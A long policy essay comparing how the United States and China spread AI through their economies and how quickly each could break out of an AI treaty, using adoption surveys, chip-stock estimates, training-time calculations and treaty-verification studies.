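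In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding held to his view even though Chinese models had by then beaten Western ones on some tests. He cited a Chinese report that many industrial companies "do not really use large models" because the models did badly at specialized tasks and cost a lot to adapt. Small companies can get AI most easily through the cloud, but Ding thinks government controls have held the cloud back. Censorship and rules on where companies may store data make foreign cloud services hard to use, and large state-owned firms hesitate to trust outside providers with their data. China is also short of trained AI workers, by five million according to one official estimate.

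Ding added that other countries have an implementation gap too. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every day. His evidence ends in 2024, before the Chinese government issued a national plan for spreading AI in 2025.

### The AI Plus plan

China's State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, addressed its "AI Plus" plan to every provincial government and ministry. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots, household appliances and wearables.

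The State Council did not specify what these target percentages are shares of. They could be shares of people who own such a device, of devices sold or of firms that use an agent. Official media gave different accounts. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) repeated the plan's wording about devices and agents. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) mentioned only the devices. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025), in the official Science and Technology Daily, referred to 70 percent adoption of AI applications across the six fields. VandeHei's version, AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, is more ambitious than the plan's text.

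The definition matters because people replace their phones every few years, whether or not they want AI. Suppose 80 of the 100 households in a town buy phones with a built-in AI assistant, but only ten ever use it. Counting ownership would put the town past the 2027 target, even though far too few households use the assistant to meet it.

Ministries then write more detailed plans for their own industries. For manufacturing, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other central bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they want 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses that other factories can copy, and 1,000 companies to serve as models. They encourage state firms under the central government to go first. Local governments are to give companies vouchers to help pay for computing power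 and AI models, and teams of experts are to visit factories and industrial parks.

Officials have to carry out this plan, but private factories can ignore it. Most of the measures encourage or subsidize adoption, and several resemble what Ding recommends for the United States, including vouchers and advisers for small firms. The numerical targets are a weaker part of the plan. China has roughly half a million industrial companies above the official size threshold, so 1,000 model companies are about one in 500. Officials could find that many without changing anything at the rest, much as Soviet ministries could point to their showcase factories.

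The American government has set no comparable target. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes adoption mainly by loosening regulation and leaves the decision to buyers. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the American strategy as a bet on the most advanced models and the Chinese strategy as smaller investments spread across manufacturing and consumer products.

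### Do 16 percent of Chinese people use AI, or 50 percent?

In the most widely quoted international comparison, Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, one that produces things like text, images or code. The table gives the percentages from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
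|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 |

By these figures, the American lead grew from 11 to 15 percentage points in less than a year, and China fell below the world average. The American share rose again, to 33.0 percent, in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release.

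The Chinese government counted more than 700 million generative AI users at the end of June 2026, or about half the population. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) takes the figure from a report by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body. Microsoft's 16.4 percent works out to about 160 million people.

The CNNIC also counts schoolchildren and pensioners, but that can't explain a difference of this size. Even if 200 million of its users were outside Microsoft's age range, the other 500 million would be about half the working-age people in China. Officials may have inflated the number, but they would have had to more than quadruple it to account for the difference.

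Microsoft's method probably explains more of the difference. The company starts with usage data from over a billion Windows devices (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, 2026). It then adjusts for how many people have a computer and how much people in each country use phones compared with computers (*AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025).

Microsoft's estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for phones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 40 percent of the population has a computer and 20 percent of those computer users use AI, so that AI users on computers make up 8 percent of the population. The national figure is 16 percent if there are two AI users in total for each one on a computer, and 48 percent if there are six. Many Chinese people use AI only on their phones, through Chinese apps that Microsoft has little data on. Our World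 in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the estimate less certain.

Microsoft's estimate for China seems too low. The data company QuestMobile counted about 170 million monthly users of ByteDance's Doubao alone in September 2025, more than Microsoft's figure implies for all AI products in China at the time.

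Microsoft seems to undercount Americans as well. In an August 2025 survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, about 55 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, around twice Microsoft's figure. The CNNIC's number also comes from surveys, so it is better compared with the St. Louis Fed's figure than with Microsoft's. By that comparison, China reached 50 percent perhaps a year after the United States. The surveys cover different age groups, so the lag is approximate, but Americans were probably ahead in personal use, and the gap is probably much smaller than Microsoft's table suggests.

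The CNNIC's total doesn't show how heavily people use AI. The most common use in its report was simply getting answers to questions, which 76 percent of users did.

### Use by firms

Chinese organizations look stronger in business surveys. CSIS cites a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research in which 83 percent of Chinese organizations were using generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, though slightly more American organizations had fully implemented it. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, the two regions were almost level.

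| Percent of McKinsey respondents who regularly used AI | Greater China | North America |
|---|---|---|
| For work only | 25 | 15 |
| For work and personal purposes | 31 | 42 |
| **Total** | **56** | **57** |

Use at work was therefore about equal, but North Americans were more likely to use AI in their private lives as well, which fits the American lead in personal use. McKinsey's totals can be level while Microsoft's are far apart because they cover different populations. Business surveys mostly reach people in established companies, often managers, so they miss most of China's farmers, delivery riders and small shopkeepers. McKinsey's regions are also larger than the two countries, since North America includes Canada, for example.

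A survey's definition of use can affect its results even more than its choice of respondents. An organization may count as a user if one department has tried a chatbot. In 2024 the US Census Bureau asked a broad sample of American firms, including very small ones, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. About 6 percent said yes, less than a tenth of the SAS figure for American organizations that year.

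Ding's prediction is about depth of use, and there is little evidence on that. The small American lead in full implementation is consistent with his prediction, but it is much smaller than the two-to-one gap in cloud use that he reported for 2018. CSIS still describes Chinese cloud adoption as relatively low, and three American companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, hold more than half of the world cloud market. The American lead in cloud computing is a real advantage because small firms can rent AI through the cloud without buying servers or hiring specialists to run them.

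American firms can also adopt Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. CSIS warns that comparisons of national adoption therefore credit American diffusion capacity for some of the work of Chinese developers. But Ding would probably see using foreign models as an American strength, since American manufacturers in the nineteenth century gained a great deal from German chemistry.

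### Factory robots

China is furthest ahead in factories, where it had 2,027,200 robots in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. That is about five times as many, but China also has about four times as many people, so it has only about a quarter more robots per person. Relative to manufacturing output, China has roughly three times as many robots as the United States.

Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, citing reports from 2019 and 2020, but that description is out of date. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI, however, so a count of robots is a poor measure of how far AI has spread. The robots may give China an advantage later if better AI lets factories do more with machines they already own.

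### Which countries use AI most?

Countries with similar governments are not close together in Microsoft's ranking, as these figures for the first quarter of 2026 show. They should be closer if authoritarian rule had a strong effect on AI use.

| Country | Government | Percent using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Authoritarian | 70.1 |
| Singapore | Elections, but one ruling party since independence | 63.4 |
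| Norway | Democracy | 48.6 |
| Ireland | Democracy | 48.4 |
| Qatar | Authoritarian | 41.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | Authoritarian | 29.4 |
| Vietnam | Authoritarian | 26.5 |
| Japan | Democracy | 22.5 |
| India | Democracy | 17.6 |
| Russia | Authoritarian | 9.5 |
| Cuba | Authoritarian | 6.7 |

The Emirates had reached 73.3 percent by the second quarter, according to a Thai news report by InfoQuest (2026). The Emirates and Singapore show that AI can spread very widely in a country without competitive politics. But seven of the top ten countries are democracies, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the success of the leading countries, democratic or not, to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and the use of AI in government.

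The top two, the Emirates and Singapore, are also small, rich and highly urban, and most residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of whom came to work. Comparing Singapore with all of China is a little like comparing San Francisco with the entire United States.

Vietnam makes a better comparison with China. It is also a one-party communist state, and it is poorer, yet Microsoft's estimate of AI use there is ten points higher. ChatGPT is officially available in Vietnam but not in China. The difference may come from China's separation from American products or from Microsoft's difficulty in measuring Chinese ones, but it can't come from communist rule, which the two countries share.

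A good product can raise AI use quickly under any government. AI use in South Korea, a democracy, rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. Microsoft links part of this growth to the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that worked much better in Korean than earlier ones.

The ranking isn't precise enough for a proper statistical test of whether AI adoption differs by regime type. Twelve West African countries, including Benin and Togo, have identical percentages in all three periods, which suggests that Microsoft used a regional estimate for all of them.

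### Do people want it?

American companies develop many of the best AI products, but the United States ranks only 21st in using them. Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* attributes this partly to a lack of public trust. About 67 percent of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*.

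*The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) reports that Americans worry most about data centres, lost jobs and harm to education. In a June 2026 poll, more than half feared that they or someone in their household would lose a job to AI. Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to pause data centre construction. Chinese residents have far less power to stop a project their government supports, so public opposition is one way democracy could slow AI down. But Culbreth expects many of the bills to fail, and people who campaign against a data centre may still use a chatbot every day.

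Trust is a poor guide to how much a country uses AI. In international surveys, the Chinese report far more trust in AI than Americans do, but Americans are probably ahead in personal use. The French tend to be wary of AI, yet France ranks fifth in use. Using AI could also increase trust, because people who find a tool helpful may stop worrying about it.

Culbreth thinks China has made AI more attractive by putting it into daily life. Shoppers can pay by smiling at a camera, and a traffic system in Hangzhou has reportedly sped up traffic by 15 percent. Culbreth also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who mentions delivery robots and robot waiters in the larger cities but says they aren't yet very widespread.

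China's rulers also worry about AI. In September 2026 the country's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that it could threaten "political security", as VandeHei reports. Similar fears delayed the internet in several authoritarian states during the 1990s. Beijing has so far promoted AI while censoring its output. The censorship makes chatbots harder to build but has not kept them from the public.

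### Are state targets closing the gap?

Competition between companies has probably done more than official targets to spread AI among the Chinese public. Supporters of the command view can point to 700 million users, a huge number of robots and business use that already matches the American level, but the timing makes it hard to credit AI Plus. Both business surveys came before the plan, and so did the fastest growth in personal use. The CNNIC counted 249 million users in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. During those six months, DeepSeek released a powerful free model, and larger companies rushed to offer it or compete with it. The number grew by about 185 million in the following year, most of which came after the plan.

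AI Plus may do more in manufacturing, where firms need data, advice and money to redesign their work. The manufacturing plan appeared only in January 2026, so it is too early to expect much from it.

Sceptics expect the targets to raise reported adoption more than actual use. Chinese companies have relabelled ordinary spending as research to get a tax cut, and local governments have built data centres that few people used. A target for the penetration rate would be even easier to meet this way, because the rate is undefined. This suspicion is most convincing for things officials count and subsidize, such as industrial agents and model companies. It is less convincing for personal use, such as asking a chatbot for help with homework, because officials don't require it.

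Ding's essay adds that productivity growth in China fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in 2009–18, despite heavy investment in technology. However, those years came before generative AI, and growth slowed in other countries too. Weak productivity today would not prove the sceptics right, because new technologies can take decades to deliver their full benefit, as electric motors did in factories.

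A better test would compare factories that adopted AI under the plan with similar ones that didn't, as Branstetter and Li did for Made in China 2025. A simpler test is whether factories start paying for their AI systems after their vouchers run out. Those that do have presumably found the systems useful, while those that installed them to please local officials will probably let them lapse.

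## Which view better predicts the speed of an AI breakout?

Spreading AI through an economy takes years because hundreds of thousands of firms have to find uses for it. A breakout requires only one project to build one system, so a country that spreads AI slowly could still break out quickly.

Ding acknowledged this limit to his theory in his Senate testimony, saying that his findings concern long-run economic growth and have "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. He accepted that when the concern is military power, it may be right to ask who can produce an advanced system at all. An army can field a new weapon early but take a long time to supply it to all its units.

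His theory is therefore little help in predicting breakout time. The market view has a simpler argument, that American companies have already bought far more chips than Chinese ones. At present that advantage probably outweighs anything Beijing could gain by giving orders, but some kinds of agreement would greatly reduce the American advantage.

### Where the time goes

A government attempting an AI breakout has to decide to do it, gather chips and the power and buildings to run them, train the model, and find researchers skilled enough to make it work. State command and a large private sector help with different steps.

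| Stage | How command could save time | How a large private sector could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Fewer people can block it | Very little |
| Chips | The state can transfer them without bargaining | There are more chips to transfer |
| Power and buildings | The state can override local opposition | Companies have experience of building fast |
| Training run | Only by adding chips | More chips make the run shorter |
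| Research skill | The state can assign experts to one project | Companies train and attract more experts |

The decision is probably the shortest stage in both countries. American presidents can leave international agreements without a vote in Congress. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Trump took the country out of the Iran deal in 2018 with an announcement.

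Neither the American nor the Chinese government has put anyone clearly in charge of advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several American agencies competing for control over model testing, and at least eight Chinese bodies involved in AI, including the internet regulator and the army. Xi could overrule the Chinese bodies, as Mao's commission overruled other agencies to build the atomic bomb, but this would save weeks or months, while the later stages of a breakout could take years.

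### How long would the training run take?

The length of a training run depends on four numbers:

time = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the number of operations the run requires, N the number of chips, p the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the utilization, or the share of that top speed the chips achieve in practice.

Suppose training the forbidden system takes 5×10^27 operations, which is 5,000 times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Suppose also that a government has one million chips, that each can perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, and that the run uses 35 percent of that capacity. The run would then take about 165 days. With a seventh of the chips, it would take about 1,160 days, or more than three years. The whole project would take longer in both cases, because developers also need chips for experiments and failed attempts.

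Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency in November 2026 that America has a seven-to-one advantage over China in compute. If he is right, the Chinese government would have to gather every AI chip in the country to match what Washington would get by gathering 14 percent (1/7) of America's. Beijing could therefore mobilize a much larger share of its chips than Washington and still have fewer of them.

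Independent estimates of the ratio vary, partly because researchers count different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | US advantage | Share of the American total that equals all of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Chip clusters located in each country | 5 to 1 | 20% |
| Wang, November 2026 | Compute capacity | 7 to 1 | 14% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips owned by five American companies and by all Chinese ones | 14 to 1 | 7% |

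The 14 to 1 ratio in the last row comes from two Epoch AI findings. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, a share that had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. For a breakout, a chip's location probably matters more than its owner, because a government can most easily seize chips on its own territory. Some of the five companies' data centres are abroad, so the ratio is likely too high for this purpose.

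Estimates of China's chip stock may also be too low. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including through traders in Southeast Asia and universities. If Chinese companies had twice as many chips as Epoch AI counted, the ratio would fall to about 7 to 1. The 880,000 chips that Washington has since approved for sale could roughly double the Chinese total if they all arrived, but the American total has been growing quickly too.

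### What if Washington is slow?

Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a training run, while better organization saves a fixed number of days. In the example, suppose China gathers its chips in a month and the United States takes a year. The American project still finishes first, after about 530 days, compared with about 1,190 for the Chinese one.

But both countries have far more chips than the example gives them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. China's 5 percent would be about 750,000, enough to finish the same run in 220 days. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025 and used roughly half of them for research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. With those research chips, it could finish the run in about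 195 days without taking any from its customers.

Delays matter more with stocks this large. If Beijing again gathers all its chips in a month, it finishes after 250 days. If Washington uses five million chips, about half of what the five companies own, its run lasts only 33 days, so it must gather them within seven months to finish first. These assumptions are generous to both governments. Nobody has trained one model on five million chips at once, and no Chinese leader could take every chip without shutting down the AI services that hundreds of millions of people use.

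### Chips, buildings and electricity

Washington would need to deal with only a few companies, since five own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top AI developers, so a government could take chips from less urgent work before taking any from the leading laboratories.

Beijing has been preparing to pool its chips. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a national network meant to let companies use idle data centres anywhere in the country, and new central control over where local governments build them. These measures should help in a breakout, but they can't turn scattered and mismatched equipment into one large training cluster. Beijing also may not know where all the chips are, because companies that smuggled in Nvidia chips, or bought them against official guidance,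 have good reason not to report them.

If the existing buildings are unsuitable, construction adds months. Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months, and that the fastest large AI facility so far took about four. The four-month project was probably Colossus, which would mean that a private company in a democracy built the fastest one. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus in Memphis in 2024 and equipped it with its own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

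Electricity is China's clearest advantage, but a single breakout wouldn't need much of it. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, or about 1.1 gigawatts per million H100-equivalents. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and the United States about 200. Even the American figure is almost 200 times what a million H100-equivalents require. Delivering that much power to one site is harder than generating it, and a government that can ignore objections from neighbours and utilities may save a lot of time there.

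### Why Dan Wang changed his mind

Wang used to think China was better placed to win in the long run. He contrasts the Chinese "engineering state" with the United States, a "lawyerly society" that protects individual initiative. China had the electricity, more researchers and better coordinated efforts to bring AI into the economy. Its public was also more than twice as likely to feel optimistic about AI. The only large obstacle he saw was compute. If China learned to make leading chips, or persuaded Washington to lift its export controls, it would be ahead in almost everything else.

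By November 2026 he had changed his mind, mainly because the gap in compute was still widening. American laboratories get the newest chips, while Chinese ones have to rent or smuggle them. He also thought fear of the government and a poor economy were holding Chinese companies back. China's main share index had fallen 12 percent since the start of the year, while the American market had risen about 10 percent.

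His argument is about which country will lead over many years, so only part of it applies to a breakout. A weak stock market would hardly stop a government that had decided to pay for one huge project, and founders might obey the state faster if they fear it. China's shortage of chips would still slow it down, because even an obedient industry can't train a model quickly without enough of them. Its lead in electricity is of little use until it has more chips to power.

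### How much can China do without American models?

Wang estimates that the best American models are six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap in research skill may be larger than that lead suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in a November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies would have strong reason to cut off access to their models once a breakout began.

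Gan models how much this could matter. A follower closes the gap partly through its own research, which adds a steady amount each month, and partly by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader pauses, the follower draws level after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap when the pause begins, a is the follower's own progress per month and δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month.

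Suppose the follower is six units behind and at first moves at one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. The formula gives 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at a constant speed, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower could learn nothing from the leader, it would need 30 months (6/0.2). Gan's fuller model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. It starts from nearly the same split, with 81 percent of the follower's progress coming from the leader. Gan inferred that share from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese companies copy.

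Chinese developers also innovate. They widely use "mixture of experts" designs, which run only the parts of a model needed for a given question, and DeepSeek introduced a way to compress what a model holds in memory. They publish more than the leading American companies, so a Chinese crash programme could start with methods its engineers already share, whereas an American project would have to bring together rival teams that keep secrets from one another.

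Orders are of limited use in recruiting talent. The Chinese government can assign researchers inside China to one project, but it can't recall the many Chinese researchers who have joined American companies for higher pay and more compute. Orders also work badly when nobody knows the right technical approach, as Hymans found in the nuclear projects.

The speed of a breakout also depends on which models are permitted at the start, because a stronger model speeds up the remaining work. *AI Breakout Time* therefore recommends destroying the weights (the stored numbers that make a model work) of the most capable existing systems. The paper predicted that, at the current pace, AI would be able to improve itself without human help within one or two years, less than the two to three years that the proposal is meant to guarantee.

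### Can a democracy order AI companies to build?

The US government has considerable power to direct industry even in peacetime, which makes the American lead in chips more useful. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, presidents have made companies put government orders ahead of all others. Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. A president could use the same power to claim computing time. But most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and they would be a poor way to make unwilling researchers do good work.

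Courts can also stop a president. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and the companies got their mills back. A Chinese company would not be able to reverse such a seizure in court.

In June 2026, the US government showed how fast it can act against an AI company without a new law or a declared war. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, an export-control order forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1 (Cain 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*).

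This episode is good evidence that Washington can stop a company, but weaker evidence that it can make one build something. Officials can more easily tell whether a company has withdrawn a product than whether its engineers are doing their best. The government's other main policy that summer was milder. Cain describes an August meeting at the White House about a voluntary framework that would give officials 30 days to test new models before release.

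However, the US government might not have to order companies to do much in a breakout. The leading companies were already racing to build the most capable models they could, and an agreement would be the main thing holding them back. If the government left the agreement, it could lift the restrictions and offer to pay the companies. A democracy may therefore need its power to compel companies more to keep an AI agreement than to break out of one.

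### If a treaty seals the existing chips

If an agreement locked up or destroyed existing chips, or left both countries with equal numbers, the present ratio would matter much less. With equal stocks, the same training run would take both sides the same time, so whoever decided and organized faster would finish first. The command view would be strongest in this case. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

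If the treaty seals the old chips and both countries have to rely on new ones, production decides. Suppose chips come out of the factories at a steady rate r per second and start work at once. The number at work grows from zero, so the average over the whole period is half the final number, and the run takes

time = √(2C / (r × p × u))

Based on Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026, Huawei will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s a year and Nvidia about 23 million. The same 5×10^27 operations would take about 370 days on Huawei's chips and about 73 on Nvidia's. Nvidia's 26-to-1 advantage in production gives it only about a 5-to-1 advantage in time, because the time needed falls with the square root of the production rate.

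Washington couldn't count on all of Nvidia's output, since most of it comes from factories in Taiwan, which China could blockade. With a tenth of that output, the American run would take about 230 days, and a five-month delay in getting organized would be enough to lose the race. But China's production also depends partly on foreign memory chips, which a breakout would probably cut off.

Electricity would matter more in this situation. At OpenAI's rate of power use, running a year's output of Nvidia chips would take about 25 gigawatts, and the United States has been adding only about 30 gigawatts of capacity a year for all purposes. Running a year's output of Huawei chips would take about one gigawatt, and China adds roughly 300 a year. Newer American chips use less power for the same work, and much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated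 maximum. Even so, the United States could run short of power before it had installed all its chips, whereas China would almost certainly run short of chips first.

### After a long pause

Private AI companies need revenue, so if a treaty bans the training of powerful models for ten years, they will have little reason to keep teams that know how to do it, and investors will stop paying for ever larger data centres. A government that keeps employing its own specialists could then restart sooner than one that relies on private companies.

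A similar breakout happened in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, after preparing in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating, and exploded the largest bomb in history within two months. The United States conducted a small underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

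The lesson for democracies may be to prepare better. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the American government kept its weapons laboratories busy and for years stayed ready to resume such tests. It did this while remaining a democracy, but Congress had to keep funding work that might never be needed.

Whether an AI agreement reduces private capacity depends on its terms. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban most of the work that advanced AI companies now do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a softer deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040 but let dozens of companies keep developing AI under supervision. Private capacity would probably grow under such a deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns of "dry tinder", the chips that pile up during a pause and could make development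 faster and more dangerous if the pause ends. Finke adds that companies that expect an agreement to expire could prepare for that date without a government order.

### A secret breakout

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could find most undeclared data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if someone did. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would take about four and a half years to complete the run in the example, and one with 10,000 would take about 45.

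Plan A supports a similar conclusion through different reasoning. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's compute if it started a year before the deal.

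The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the hidden chips, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some. Such a small percentage comes to so many chips because the world is likely to have many more by 2029, when the deal would begin. With 1.5 million chips, a hidden project could finish the run in the example in about 110 days, so the estimate of more than a decade must assume that an intelligence explosion takes far more compute than one such run, or that a hidden project would fall behind in software. Published breakout times differ by years partly because they use different end points.

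Authoritarian rule makes it easier to keep an AI project secret. Listed American companies have to publish their spending, and their employees can talk to journalists or to Congress. Beijing can prevent most such disclosures, and the smuggling routes that Kondi describes show that many chips already change hands secretly. A large private sector helps very little in a hidden project. But state control can't make a hidden project fast while China has so few chips.

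### Better software

If researchers find ways to train the same system with fewer operations, the country with fewer chips benefits more in absolute terms. The table uses the original example, in which the United States has one million chips and China has a seventh as many, with the added assumption that software becomes three times as efficient each year.

| Operations needed | Chinese run, days | American run, days | Difference, about |
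|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^27 | 1,157 | 165 | 990 days |
| A third as many, after one year | 386 | 55 | 330 days |
| A ninth as many, after two years | 129 | 18 | 110 days |

The United States trains seven times as fast in every row, but its lead shrinks from almost three years to less than four months. Four months of argument in Washington could then delay the United States by more time than its extra chips save. The command view therefore becomes more plausible as software improves, even if China never catches up in chips.

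An agreement might not prevent such gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines limits on the hardware researchers may use and the number of operations they may run, and concludes that these caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically. For example, researchers could get around a hardware limit by running the permitted chips for longer.

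Many competing companies will probably find improvements sooner than one state laboratory, which supports the market view. But Chinese and American engineers read each other's papers, so discoveries made in one country spread to the other.

### Would Beijing choose to break out?

A government's ability to break out quickly matters only if it wants to. Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI that is useful in many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. Osaji thinks Beijing cares more about cheap models that other countries will adopt than about having the most powerful one. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) question how real the race is. But China's goals could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that one system would decide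 the balance of power.

China's weaker position gives it a reason to keep an agreement. Plan A expects China to accept a deal partly because it is losing the current race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. If China broke out openly, the United States would start racing too, with several times as many chips.

Gan's model quantifies the same incentive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A government that expects a 32 percent chance of being discovered in time for the other to respond gains nothing on average by cheating, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and made them equal for both countries. A country with far fewer chips should expect less than 1.0 from an open race, so a smaller chance of discovery would deter it.

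The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that China would keep its word. It argues that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and expects AI rules to constrain the United States more. But a breakout would be riskier for China than breaking a trade rule, because it could start an immediate race that China would probably lose, whereas trade violations usually lead to years of legal argument. The trade record is therefore a better reason to worry about secret cheating than about an open breakout.

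The United States faces the opposite temptation, because it would be more likely to win an open race as long as its companies keep their lead in chips. Any new president could decide that the agreement was holding the country back.
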